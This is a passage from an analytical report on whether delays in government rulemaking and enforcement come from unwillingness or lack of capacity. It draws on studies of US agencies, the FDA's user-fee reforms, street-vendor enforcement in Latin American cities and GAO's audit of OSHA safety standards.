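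Bednar also used a 2020 survey of federal executives to find out who influences which rules agencies work on. The respondents included 492 who took part in rulemaking. Those in executive agencies ranked political appointees, the president and the president's budget office, which includes OIRA, as the strongest influences on the list of planned rules. In independent commissions, appointees came first and OIRA had little influence. When asked about the change of president in 2017, 77 per cent of respondents in executive agencies said their agency's policy agenda had changed moderately or significantly, as did 60 per cent in the commissions.

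Only 9 per cent of the executives who received the survey completed it, and the questions about rulemaking agendas covered a single presidency. Still, the answers help reconcile Bednar with Potter. A president's appointees may decide which rules an agency starts, while career staff keep some influence over how quickly it finishes them.

### When Congress commands a rule

Haeder and Yackee (2022), in *Handmaidens of the legislature?*, measured delay from an earlier starting point. They took 348 laws from 1950 to 1987 that gave the Department of the Interior new power to write rules, and recorded the time from each law to the department's first proposal under it. They call a mandate *narrow* if the law says the department "shall" or "must" write a rule, and *broad* if it says "may". Congress gave 69 narrow mandates and 279 broad ones.

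A year after the law passed, Interior had proposed a rule under about half of the narrow mandates and fewer than a fifth of the broad ones. After four years the shares were about 60 and 25 per cent. Interior responded to narrow mandates even faster when Congress had shown its interest in other ways, for example by holding hearings. Under broad mandates, the department's own circumstances mattered more. It proposed rules sooner when it had more staff in Washington, a smaller backlog and more recent practice at writing rules.

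This comes close to an incentive test, since the same department moved faster when the law left it less choice. Interior probably had the capacity to act sooner on some of its broad mandates and used that capacity elsewhere. But Congress did not issue its commands at random. It may have reserved them for rules that were urgent, easy to write or already popular with the department, which would have moved quickly anyway. And when the department issued no rule under a broad mandate, it was not necessarily delaying, because Congress had left it free to decide that no rule was needed.

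### Does procedure itself slow rules down?

In the 1990s the law professors Thomas McGarity and Richard Pierce argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because courts, presidents and Congress had required so many analyses and reviews that agencies struggled to issue rules at all. If they were right, procedure would account for much of the delay that outsiders blame on reluctance, and removing some requirements would help willing agencies everywhere.

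The evidence that procedures generally slow rulemaking is thin. Jason and Susan Yackee tested the claim in 2010, and Bednar describes their evidence on which procedures speed rules up and which slow them down as mixed. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, lists several earlier studies with similar findings. Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong analysed 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found barely any association between White House review and the time a rule took. In 2002 Stuart Shapiro compared matched American states with different procedural hurdles and found that partisan factors, not the procedures, affected how quickly they made rules.

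Some agencies can be in serious trouble even if rulemaking has not slowed on average. Bednar suggests that procedural burdens weigh more heavily on agencies with little capacity, which would help to explain why they take longer. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (2019), a study of economically significant rules over four years, found that agencies finished sooner when they closely involved a wider range of staff. A body might therefore gain speed by bringing its lawyers, economists and scientists together, without hiring anyone or dropping any required steps.

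### Where the results agree and conflict

No single cause explains the delays in these studies. Potter and Bednar both found that rules took longer when the agency and the president were further apart politically. Bolton and colleagues and Bednar both found that shortages of capacity slow rulemaking and weaken the president's efforts to speed it up. These findings are not fully independent, since Potter worked on two of the studies and all three draw on federal rules from overlapping periods, but they rest on different measures of capacity and politics.

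The findings on workload conflict. OIRA took longer when it was overloaded, but in Bednar's data, agencies with more rules in progress finished each one slightly faster. This may be partly because agencies that constantly write rules have routines for it. Haeder and Yackee also found that the Interior Department was quicker when it was writing more rules. An office that reviews other agencies' drafts gains no such advantage from a growing backlog.

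The studies also conflict on politics. Haeder and Yackee found no sign that the Interior Department proposed rules sooner when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, while Potter found that hostile overseers slowed rules considerably. Party control is a cruder measure than disagreement between a particular agency and its overseers. Haeder and Yackee's data on proposals also end in 1990, and they acknowledge that presidents have since gained stronger tools for directing agencies. They also studied the wait before a proposal, when an agency has committed itself to less and has less to protect.

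Bednar judges that capacity affects completion more than control does. This ranking is less secure than the finding that both matter. He measured capacity from detailed personnel records, but his measure of will, ideological distance, has the same value for every rule an agency proposes under one president. It therefore misses cases where leaders push hard for one rule and neglect another. Such a rough measure is likely to make will look less important than it is.

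### Why an average cannot diagnose one rule

Even a perfectly measured average would leave the cause of a particular delay uncertain. Suppose that an average agency leaves 36 of every 100 rules unfinished after a fixed period, which is the overall share in Bednar's data. In a Cox model, the share that another agency leaves unfinished is the average share raised to the power of that agency's relative hazard. Bednar's headline figures then give:

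high-capacity agency: 0.36^1.57 = 0.20

low-capacity agency: 0.36^0.74 = 0.47

The low-capacity agency leaves 47 rules unfinished. If extra capacity caused the whole difference and never kept a rule from being finished, the agency would have finished 27 of the 47 with high capacity and left the other 20 unfinished. Someone asking about one stalled rule cannot learn from the average which group it belongs to. With the smaller effects calculated earlier, 20 and 16 per cent, the low-capacity agency leaves 42 rules unfinished and the high-capacity one leaves 29. Low capacity would then explain only 13 of the 42.

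The average effect of political hostility is also an unreliable guide to how a single agency will behave. Hostile overseers slow rules down on average, but the EPA kept its usual pace after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010. Potter's earlier *Writing the Rules of the Game* (2014) reports that House committees called the head of the EPA to testify 12 times in a year, yet the agency issued more than 150 significant rules during that Congress, about as many as in previous ones.

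The averages are most useful as a starting estimate. If an agency is known to have few experienced policy staff, an observer can reasonably begin by giving more weight to incapacity. Evidence about the rule itself, such as how many people the agency assigned to it and whether they had already given their leaders a draft, should then count for more than the averages.

### Rules that agencies never begin

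Bednar's completion data include a rule only if an agency formally proposed it. Agencies that block rules by never starting them can therefore look efficient in such data. Suppose Congress authorises two agencies to write 20 rules each. One proposes all 20 and finishes 12. The other proposes only the five its leaders like and finishes four. A study of proposals would record completion rates of 60 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second, although the second has issued a third as many rules.

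The starting point affects the results in real data too. Potter calculated that nearly three quarters of more than 4,000 proposals from 2000 to 2010 became binding rules. In *From Legislation to Regulation*, Yackee and Yackee (2016) started from the laws instead. Over more than 40 years, the agencies they studied issued rules in response to only about 40 per cent of the authorisations Congress had given them. Many of those authorisations were optional, but in a fairly large minority of cases the agencies failed to issue a rule even when Congress had clearly ordered one.

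An agency may propose few rules because it lacks capacity as well as because it lacks will. Bednar found that in a presidential first term, an agency one standard deviation above the average in capacity proposed about nine significant rules more than an average agency, a large gap given that the overall average was about 16. Weaker agencies, or the presidents directing them, may be avoiding rules the agencies would struggle to finish. If so, the rules that weak agencies do propose are the more manageable ones, and a study of completion alone will understate the effect of low capacity.

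Haeder and Yackee measured time from the date a law passed, which recovers some of the missing rules, but only those that a law mentions. Interior's review of its offshore drilling procedures began with a commission's recommendation and never reached a proposal, so neither kind of data would include it.

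## What happens when resources or incentives change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the kind of staffing change that Bednar's data lacked. Between 1980 and 1992 it took about 30 months on average to review and approve a new drug, and AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies complained about the wait. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made companies pay towards the cost of reviewing their applications. The FDA hired more reviewers, and two years later its average review time had fallen to less than 20 months, according to Olson (2002).

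Holland, in *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement*, reached the opposite conclusion about street vending in Bogotá, Lima and Santiago. How often the authorities acted against unlicensed vendors depended heavily on which voters the mayor relied on, and little on money. Reviewing drugs and running police operations are different from writing rules, but they happen often enough for researchers to see what follows a change in staff or leadership.

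### More reviewers and faster reviews

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000. Review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than whether it came from Congress or industry.

Carpenter and his co-authors found no evidence that larger or more politically active firms gained more from the fees, although critics had suspected that the fees bought the industry favourable treatment, according to the literature review in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026). According to the same review, the change began about five years before the fees did, and the FDA could have achieved nearly all of the improvement by redirecting its existing funds. This suggests that the FDA had been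 short of reviewers and that ordinary public money would have helped just as much.

The share of the improvement that new staff can explain depends on who counts as staff. Olson puts the FDA's drug centre at 1,408 full-time posts in 1992 and 1,780 in 2000. At 3.3 months per 100 people, the extra 372 would save about 12 months. The median approval time for standard drugs fell by a similar amount, from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), an audit by GAO, the watchdog that works for Congress. But GAO counted everyone who worked on drug and biologic reviews, and found an increase of about 1,000. At the same rate, they would have saved 33 months, which is longer than the reviews originally took. The saving per person must therefore shrink at some point, so the 3.3-month figure is unsuitable for predicting the effect of a very large increase in staff.

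### Money and deadlines arrived together

The fee law also gave the FDA's leaders a new reason to hurry. While the bill was in committee, the agency's commissioner, David Kessler, promised Congress that the FDA would aim to review the most novel drugs within six months and the rest within 12. The law was to expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, so the FDA risked losing the fees if it missed its targets. A 1962 law had set a limit of 180 days, but the FDA seldom if ever met it. Olson suggests this was partly because nothing in that law forced or encouraged the agency to do so.

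Olson thinks these incentives explain much of the drop in the FDA's review times. Before the 1992 reform, reviews were slower in years when the agency had more staff, and several budget increases had barely shortened them. Using annual averages from 1971 to 1998, she found that the reform cut review times by 34 to 35 per cent after adjusting for budget, staff and workload.

Her evidence has weaknesses too. Congress may have added staff because a backlog was growing, in which case more staff would coincide with slower reviews even if every new reviewer sped up the work. Her 34 per cent is the change after the reform that staffing and workload could not explain, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time. She also had 28 annual averages, whereas Carpenter and his co-authors had hundreds of individual applications.

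Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, tried to separate the effect of the fee laws from the improvement already under way. From 662 drug approvals, they found that approval times had been falling by about 1.7 per cent a year before the fees. The typical time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have fallen only to 20.4, so the fee laws account for about six of the ten months saved. (The paper describes the fall to 20.4 months as 6 per cent, but it is 16.) Most of the gain came in the first five years. The estimate treats the fee laws as a single package, so it cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the deadlines.

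The pattern of approval dates is better evidence that the deadlines changed behaviour. A 2012 study led by Carpenter, which Forrest and colleagues summarise, found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, especially after the fee law. The FDA does not gain reviewers in the last weeks before each deadline, so staffing cannot easily explain the pattern. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were also more likely to receive serious safety warnings later or to leave the market for safety reasons. Part of that difference may exist because difficult drugs take longer to review, but it is still a reason to be careful about using deadlines as a remedy.

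The targets also applied to the FDA's response rather than to its final decision. The agency could meet a target by sending the company a letter listing problems to fix, which started another round of review. GAO found that the share of standard drugs and biologics approved in the first round fell from 54 per cent in 1998 to 37 per cent in 2001. Berndt and colleagues calculated that in the first five years of the fees only 14 per cent of standard drugs won approval within 12 months, although the FDA's goal was to review 90 per cent of applications in that time. An agency facing a deadline for a rule could do something similar by publishing another request for comments on the due date.

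#### Where the reviewers came from

The FDA as a whole hardly grew. GAO's figures show how it divided its staff, in full-time posts:

| Work | 1992 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and biologic reviews | 1,277 | 2,346 |
| Everything else | 7,736 | 6,571 |
| Whole agency | 9,013 | 8,917 |

The FDA's capacity to review drugs grew substantially, mainly through a shift in the agency's priorities. The share of its staff working on drug reviews rose from 14 to 26 per cent, while total staff stayed about the same. Congress caused this shift by requiring the FDA to spend the user fees only on drug reviews and to maintain its own spending on them. Congress also failed to fund several years of pay rises. The FDA covered these by cutting other work, and inspections of medical device manufacturers declined as a result.

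The FDA's leaders spent more on reviews than the minimum Congress required, by 3 to 10 per cent in most years but by 23 per cent in 1996 and 18 per cent in 1997. An FDA official told GAO that the agency had been particularly focused on meeting its goals in those two years. The deadlines therefore affected how much money and staff the reviews received, and a study that adjusts for staffing will miss that part of their effect.

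Biologics (medicines made from living sources) came under the same law, but their approvals did not get steadily faster. The median approval time was about 15 months in 1993, 32 in 1995, 12 in 1997 and 22 in 2001. The FDA approved so few each year that some of this variation is chance. The agency also told GAO that many applications needed several rounds of review because companies had left out data or had trouble making their products consistently. Hiring more reviewers can do little to shorten the time spent waiting for companies to fix these problems.

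For drugs and biologics together, the improvement lasted. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 26.6 months before the fees, 12.9 months from 1992 to 2012, and 9.9 months in the following decade.

### How a drug application differs from a contested rule

A company that applies to sell a drug wants the FDA to finish its review, because it loses sales every month that it waits. The company runs the trials, assembles the evidence, answers questions and pays a fee. Patients may also press for a decision. An earlier study by Carpenter, also in Forrest and colleagues' review, found that the FDA moved faster on drugs for diseases that had wealthy advocacy groups or attracted media coverage. The FDA's leaders thus had strong reasons to assign new reviewers to the backlog, and the fee law left them little choice.

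Firms that expect to lose from a rule would rather the agency never finished it, and they can withhold data, send long objections and threaten to sue. The people the rule would protect may not know it exists, and nobody offers to pay a fee to speed it up. Any new staff assigned to the rule may spend their time answering objections. New drug reviewers can also learn an established routine because the job repeats similar tasks, while a team writing the first rule on a new hazard has no routine to follow.

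As Berndt and colleagues note, scholars had long argued that FDA staff worried more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one, because Congress punishes the first mistake more severely. That fear may well have contributed to the agency's slowness. But if Carpenter and his co-authors are right, the same cautious agency became much faster once it had enough people.

### Street vendors and the mayors who tolerate them

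Most Latin American cities ban street vending or restrict it to certain places and hours, and vendors set up anyway. The usual explanation is that governments can't afford to stop them. Holland's alternative in *Forbearance* is that governments practise forbearance, the intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law. Poor voters are more likely to buy from vendors or to have them as friends or family, so a mayor who needs their votes has a reason to leave the vendors alone. In one survey from Bogotá, 48 per cent of poor residents approved of unlicensed vending, compared with 5 per cent of upper-class residents.

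In 2011 Holland surveyed the offices responsible for street commerce in 89 urban districts of Bogotá, Lima and Santiago. She asked how many unlicensed vendors each district had and how many enforcement operations it had carried out or requested from the police in each of the last three months. The three cities assign responsibility differently, which allowed her to check whether elections explained the pattern. The last column compares a district where half the residents are lower-class with one where a tenth are, holding budget, population and number of vendors equal.

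| City | Who sets enforcement policy | Who carries it out | Operations in the poorer district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | Elected district mayors | District police | 78% fewer |
| Santiago | Elected district mayors | National police | 73% fewer |
| Bogotá | One elected mayor for the whole city | National police | No significant difference |

In Bogotá, enforcement depended on the number of vendors rather than district poverty. A district with 2,000 more vendors had about 67 per cent more enforcement operations. If poor districts elsewhere did less simply because they were badly run, or because officials neglect the poor, the same gap should have appeared in Bogotá.

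Lima is the hardest case for Holland's argument, because its districts pay for their own police. An additional $100 million in a district's budget was associated with 13 per cent more operations. Budgets explained 1.5 per cent of the variation in enforcement, and poverty explained 31 per cent. These percentages make it unlikely that a shortage of money explains the gap in enforcement between rich and poor districts, though, for the reason Lewontin gave, they don't prove that money is useless.

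Some of Holland's other results are weaker. In Lima, mayors who had already served a term seemed freer to enforce the law in poor districts, but this result disappeared under stricter statistical assumptions, and experienced mayors in Santiago enforced less than new ones. Holland suggests that popularity may make a mayor secure enough to act against the vendors, or may itself come from having left them alone. Her figures also come largely from officials. About half of the districts estimated the number of vendors without a census, and only about a sixth kept logs of their operations, although she checked the answers against police and city records where she could.

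#### Bogotá under different mayors

Bogotá also allows a test of incentives over time, because its mayors drew support from different voters. Holland matched votes at each polling station to the income level of the surrounding area to see whether each mayor drew more support from richer or poorer voters. Mayors with poorer supporters carried out 4.7 times fewer operations. Antanas Mockus, who did best among the wealthy, oversaw almost 3,000 operations between 2001 and 2003. Luis Garzón, who did best among the poor, oversaw fewer than 100 in the next four years.

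The city's tax revenue and police budget both rose during these years. The number of vendors fell only slightly, from about 79,000 in 2006 to 73,000 in 2011, so the later mayors still had plenty to act against. The comparison covers only a few mayors, and each also brought other policies. Even so, the police had conducted thousands of operations under one mayor, so they could evidently have conducted more than 100 under the next.

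### What the mayors said, and what the police did

Holland interviewed 69 local politicians, and more than two thirds cited the "social cost" of enforcement as a reason for holding back in poor districts. On its own, this would be weak evidence. A mayor whose office is too disorganised to plan an operation may prefer to claim compassion for the poor, and politicians have little reason to admit to a researcher that they are chasing votes. It is also hard to tell from an interview whether a mayor sympathises with vendors or wants their support, although a safer seat might lead a mayor who wants their support to enforce the rules without changing what a sympathetic mayor does.

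Holland's *Forbearance* compares two tasks done by the same police, so the comparison does not rely on anyone's account of their motives. The national police in Santiago deal with both street vendors and ordinary crime. The book's appendix shows that arrests rise with the number of crimes residents report, and that poorer districts do not have fewer arrests. If the police were simply too weak to work in poor areas, arrests should be low there too.

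The comparison has limits, and Holland urges caution because Santiago has only 34 districts. Her crime data cover misdemeanours and crimes against property and public order as well as violent crimes. The police can also make arrests on their own initiative, whereas they normally clear vendors only when the local mayor asks. The comparison therefore suggests that the difference comes from the mayors. That still favours unwillingness over inability, since asking the national police for help costs a district very little.

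### Finding the stage at which cases stop

Holland followed squatting cases through each stage of enforcement. In Bogotá, a city agency uses satellite images and inspectors to find illegal buildings. Local officials then open a case, a court approves a demolition order, and the local government carries it out. Bozçağa and Holland (2018) developed this into a general method in *Enforcement Process Tracing*. Researchers follow decisions from one office to the next and compare the results with the pattern they would expect under a given explanation.

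Suppose squatters put up 1,000 illegal houses in each of two cities. In the first, inspectors find 150, officials open cases on 120, courts order 80 demolished and the mayor carries out 75 of the orders. In the second, the numbers are 900, 800, 600 and 10. Both cities leave more than 90 per cent of the houses standing. But the first city misses most of them at the inspection stage, which needs many inspectors. In the second, most cases get through the laborious stages and stop when they need the mayor's approval.

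Real cases are harder to interpret. Lima had an estimated 4,500 illegal land occupations in open court cases, and officials reported 212 evictions through legal means. Evictions that needed a local mayor's cooperation almost never went ahead, which suggests that the mayors were unwilling. But the court cases took five to ten years, and by then judges found it impractical to remove anyone. City officials also did not monitor new occupations, which could reflect a lack of inspectors or a decision not to look for squatters whom nobody intended to evict.

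### When states break European law

Governments can be both unwilling and unable. In *Obstinate and Inefficient* (2010), Tanja Börzel and colleagues compared how often EU member states broke EU law. They used a state's political power as a measure of how easily it could bear the consequences of defying the rules, and the efficiency of its bureaucracy as a measure of whether it could follow them. Powerful states broke the law most, and small states with efficient bureaucracies broke it least. Britain, then a member, complied much better than Italy, which had similar power but a less efficient bureaucracy.

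This study compares countries, much as Bednar's compares agencies, so it cannot show what would happen if Italy reformed its civil service. Political power is also an indirect measure of will, because a government that could get away with breaking a law may still want to follow it. The result still suggests that stronger penalties and better administration would each address only part of the problem.

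### What carries over to rule-writing

Tracing a decision stage by stage is the method that applies best to regulators and standards bodies. Someone studying a late rule can ask when the staff finished a draft, when the leaders approved it and when the superior cleared it. A finished draft that sits on a leader's desk for two years suggests unwillingness, as does a demolition order that awaits only a mayor's signature. If the staff never produced a draft, the evidence is less clear, because the leaders may have assigned nobody to write one.

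The FDA result doesn't mean that 100 more staff would save a rule-writing agency 3.3 months, and the Lima result doesn't mean that the agency's budget would hardly matter. Police already know how to clear a street, so lack of skill is unlikely to hold them back, but a regulator may lack the expert it needs to measure a hazard. Most agency heads also don't run for election. They answer to a president, a minister or a board, whose wishes outsiders can't infer from polling-station results.

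The remedies for weak enforcement and slow rulemaking also differ. Holland concludes that taking enforcement decisions out of politicians' hands may do more than extra money or bureaucratic reform. An agency can apply the same law to every street vendor with little discretion, but it has to decide how strict to make a new rule. Legislators can therefore limit its leaders' discretion only over whether and when to act.

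A rule-writing body also recovers more slowly from a period of unwillingness. A new mayor can order operations within days if the police unit still exists, whereas a new agency head may need years to assemble evidence and draft a rule. But in Bogotá, Gustavo Petro, who became mayor in 2012 promising to protect vendors' right to work, disbanded the police unit responsible for them. A successor who wanted to enforce the law would have had to rebuild the unit first, and someone who observed only the successor's first year could reasonably have concluded that the city was willing but unable.

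## Workplace safety standards in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, writes and enforces safety rules, called standards, for most American workplaces. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 7 years and 9 months, with the fastest taking 15 months and the slowest 19 years.

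The GAO auditors set out to learn why workplace safety standards were slow, and they could question officials whom most outsiders never meet. Even so, their director, Revae Moran, told a Senate committee that "in some cases, we were not able to tell why", according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief* (2012).

### How GAO gathered its evidence

GAO took its dates from official notices. It counted a standard as started when OSHA first asked the public for information or gave advance notice of a rule or, if OSHA had done neither, when the standard first appeared on the government's list of planned rules. To find the causes of delay, GAO interviewed current and former Labor Department officials and experts from the workers' and employers' sides. GAO therefore measured how long the standards took, but its list of causes is based on the opinions of the people it interviewed.

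The dates also don't show exactly how long OSHA worked on a standard, since work could begin well before or after the official start and could pause for years. The average leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished, such as one on beryllium, a toxic metal, which it first proposed in 1975.

OSHA standards finished in the 1980s took 70 months on average, those finished in the 1990s took 118, and those finished in the 2000s took 91. GAO could not determine why the 1990s were so slow. Grouping standards by the decade in which they were finished probably accounts for some of the difference. OSHA dates from 1971, so a standard finished in 1983 could have taken at most about 12 years, while one finished in 1996 could have taken 25. Several of the slowest standards of the 1990s were begun in the 1970s.

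### Comparisons with other agencies

At the Senate HELP Committee hearing recorded in *Time Takes Its Toll* (2012), the chairman, Tom Harkin, said that OSHA took 50 per cent longer than the EPA to issue a rule, twice as long as the Department of Transportation and five times as long as the Securities and Exchange Commission. These ratios do not come from GAO's audit, which concluded that the agencies it examined differed too much from OSHA in their governing laws and resources to serve as models.

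The Mine Safety and Health Administration shows how much those differences matter. It answers to the same secretary and president as OSHA, but it regulates a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so its staff already know the workplaces they write rules for. OSHA covers more than eight million worksites, and to study a hazard it usually has to arrange visits with employers, who can refuse. Part of the Clean Air Act gives the EPA a different advantage by listing 187 pollutants for it to regulate. The EPA does not have to prove first that each one is harmful, whereas OSHA must show that workers face a significant risk.

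### Sorting the causes

Officials and experts most often blamed OSHA's slowness on extra procedure, demanding judges and shifting priorities. Congress and presidents imposed most of the procedure, which makes it look like an outside constraint, but it slows OSHA down by using up staff time. A panel of small businesses adds about eight months. White House approval for a survey of employers takes at least a year, and OIRA normally has 90 days to review a draft. Even if these steps happened one after another, and OIRA reviewed both the proposal and the final version, they would account for only about 26 of the 93 months that a standard takes on average. The largest task may be proving that every affected industry can comply and afford to, but GAO gives no figure for how long that takes.

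New procedural requirements were added in 1993, 1996 and 2000, yet the average time OSHA took to finish a standard fell in the 2000s. This is evidence against procedure being the main cause of slowness. But OSHA finished ten standards in that decade, compared with 23 in the 1990s, and the extra work may have led it to attempt fewer rules.

Judges apply a stricter test to OSHA's standards than to most agencies' rules. OSHA must support a standard with "substantial evidence", while other agencies usually need only show that they did not act arbitrarily. The fastest standard in GAO's data took OSHA 15 months and set or updated exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants in a single rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. Labor officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards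 again.

OSHA does not control the courts, and gathering the evidence they demand uses its resources. The courts may also affect its willingness to issue standards. Several experts told GAO that court defeats had led OSHA to try to make its standards immune to legal challenge. Agency officials disagreed, saying they expected lawsuits whatever they did.

#### What "shifting priorities" can mean

Shifting priorities is the hardest of GAO's main causes to classify as unwillingness or inability. OSHA's heads typically serve for about three years, and new ones tend to change the agenda. An average standard is therefore developed under two or three heads, any of whom can let it lapse. Letting a standard lapse in this way is a matter of will, but priorities can also change because of pressure from above. In 1994 OSHA began drawing up a list of priority hazards with outside experts, then turned away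 from it after voters elected a Congress more hostile to regulation.

Staffing can also affect how quickly OSHA finishes a standard. OSHA spent most of the 1990s preparing a proposal for its ergonomics standard, which dealt with injuries from strain and repetitive work. Once leaders wanted it finished, OSHA went from the published proposal to the final standard in less than a year, compared with an average of 39 months, and issued it in November 2000. Officials told GAO that nearly 50 full-time staff in the standards office, half of OSHA's economists and seven or eight lawyers worked on it. A typical standard has about five people in total.

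The ergonomics standard shows that OSHA could move quickly when its leaders assigned enough people, but only on one large standard at a time, because other work stopped. Someone studying one of the neglected standards could fairly say either that OSHA's leaders chose to neglect it or that they lacked the staff to work on both. The hurry gained little, because Congress and the new president repealed the ergonomics standard four months after OSHA issued it.

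Deadlines give more evidence that OSHA could speed up individual standards. Congress or the courts set time limits for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. The comparison is not a clean test of incentives, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures, and OSHA had started on at least one before its deadline was set. Mine safety officials told GAO that deadlines sometimes pushed other matters aside, so a deadline may speed up one rule by delaying others.

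David Michaels, then head of OSHA, wrote in reply that GAO had found that the most time-consuming obstacles were largely beyond the agency's control. GAO had made the narrower finding that most of the proposed remedies were outside OSHA's authority. An agency head has an obvious reason to prefer Michaels's version. David Sarvadi, a lawyer who represents companies, put more of the blame on OSHA's managers and wanted them to meet their own deadlines.

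GAO made only one recommendation, that OSHA work more closely with the government's workplace-health research institute, NIOSH. The two agencies signed an agreement in 2014, and GAO closed the recommendation. OSHA officials thought that sharing risk assessments could save several months per standard, a modest gain when a standard takes nearly eight years on average.

### Nineteen years for scaffolds

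OSHA's slowest standard in the audit set safety rules for scaffolds on construction sites. OSHA started it on the same date as two related standards and later proposed all three on the same day.

| Construction standard | Started | Proposed | Finished | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairways and ladders | July 1977 | November 1986 | November 1990 | 13.3 |
| Fall protection | July 1977 | November 1986 | August 1994 | 17.1 |
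| Scaffolds | July 1977 | November 1986 | August 1996 | 19.1 |

Half of the delay to the scaffold standard came before OSHA proposed it, when all three standards were equally late. After that, OSHA finished the three one at a time. According to GAO's dates, it also finished more than 30 other significant standards between proposing the scaffold standard and completing it. OSHA was clearly able to finish standards in those years, but it kept finishing others ahead of this one.

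Work on the scaffold rule lasted through four presidencies, so one administration's hostility cannot explain all of the delay. A small staff working through a queue could have caused it, but so could a series of leaders who each thought scaffolds could wait, or objections that made the rule harder to write. GAO gives no reason for the delay. The dates weakly suggest a combination of limited staff and low priority.

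OSHA's standard for construction cranes is a useful comparison because the affected parties had agreed on it. Michael Silverstein, a former OSHA policy director who had also worked for the auto workers' union, reports that a committee of interested parties reached unanimous agreement in 2004 (*Testimony of Michael Silverstein, MD, MPH*, 2012). OSHA finished consulting small businesses in 2006, proposed the rule in 2008 and issued it in 2010. Silverstein blames the extra procedural steps, but they do not obviously account for the two years between the consultation and the proposal. If OSHA took six years to issue a rule that both sides had accepted, industry opposition is probably not the main reason for its usual pace.

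### Silica and the White House

Silica is the main ingredient of sand, and breathing its dust can cause lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. In 1974 NIOSH advised OSHA that its silica exposure limit was too weak, and OSHA announced it would consider a new one. But OSHA officials told GAO that staff had been working on the standard since 1997. If OSHA did little in the 23 years between, that suggests the standard was a low priority, but it doesn't show why.

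The Bush administration listed silica as a high priority in 2002, and a small-business panel reviewed a draft in 2003. In February 2011 OSHA sent a proposal to OIRA, and it was still there 14 months later, when the Senate held its hearing. Moran testified that OIRA generally kept to its 90-day limit and that silica was an exception.

At this stage the evidence for obstruction by a superior is fairly strong. OSHA had a finished draft but could not publish it, and a general shortage of reviewers would have delayed other OSHA drafts too. Like body C in the earlier example, OSHA moved at a good pace once its superior released the draft, which supports the same diagnosis. It published the proposal in September 2013 and the final standard in March 2016, taking 30 months for a stage that took 39 on average. The eight years between the small-business panel and the submission to OIRA remain unexplained.

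At the hearing, labour leaders criticised the Democratic Obama administration for the slow pace of new rules while Republican senators, unusually, defended it, as In These Times' *Sen. Harkin criticizes White House for delaying new workplace safety rules* describes. Harkin suspected that business lobbyists had pressed both OSHA and the White House for delay. Tom Ward, a bricklayer whose father died of silicosis at 39, told the senators that the remedy was often as simple as wetting the material or attaching a vacuum to the saw. He was right about many building sites, but OSHA also had to prove that employers in every affected industry could comply.

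### What emergency standards reveal

OSHA can skip most of its procedure in an emergency, but it must first find that workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or new hazard and that an emergency standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication, but OSHA has to replace it with a permanent one within six months.

OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down at least part of five of them. In the last case, OSHA estimated that a lower asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths from six months of exposure. The court found the estimate too uncertain to show a grave danger over so short a period. OSHA issued no more emergency standards until the COVID-19 pandemic.

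By 2020, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had been working for a decade on a permanent standard to protect health workers from infectious diseases. It had asked for information in 2010 and consulted small businesses in 2014, but had not published a proposal. In 2020, under President Trump, it refused a request from the trade union federation AFL-CIO for an emergency COVID-19 standard. President Biden took office in January 2021, and OSHA issued an emergency standard for health care that June. Biden later announced a plan to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested, and OSHA issued an emergency standard to do this eight weeks later, in November.

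OSHA's leaders and the president's wishes had changed completely between the refusal and the first emergency standard, but its staff can hardly have changed as much in five months. The incentive test therefore suggests that OSHA issued no emergency standard in 2020 because its leaders or the president did not want one. The speed with which OSHA produced the first standard also shows that its staff knew how to write infection-control requirements.

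The speed of the emergency standards is much weaker evidence that OSHA could have finished the ordinary infectious-disease standard sooner. The emergency route left out the public hearing, the small-business panel and the round of comments that normally comes first. Staff could also draw on years of earlier work. Neither emergency standard lasted. The Supreme Court blocked the vaccination rule in January 2022. OSHA withdrew most of the health-care standard in December 2021, after failing to complete a permanent version within six months, and abandoned the permanent version in January 2025.

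OSHA failed to finish even under a president who had wanted the emergency rule, which suggests that ordinary procedure was an obstacle, although the pandemic had also become less urgent. The evidence suggests that both low priority before 2020 and limited capacity to complete a full rulemaking delayed the infectious-disease standard itself, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

Mine safety officials have used emergency powers more easily than OSHA. Their law sets a similar test but allows nine months to issue the permanent rule. GAO reported that they had issued five emergency standards since 1987 without a legal challenge. Part of OSHA's difficulty therefore seems to come from the range of industries it regulates and their readiness to sue.

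### The heat standard in 2026

In 2011 petitioners asked OSHA for an emergency heat standard, but the agency relied mainly on education. It began work on a permanent standard in 2021 and published a proposal on 30 August 2024, near the end of Biden's term. The proposal would require employers to provide water and rest areas once the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reaches 80°F, and to take further measures at 90°F.

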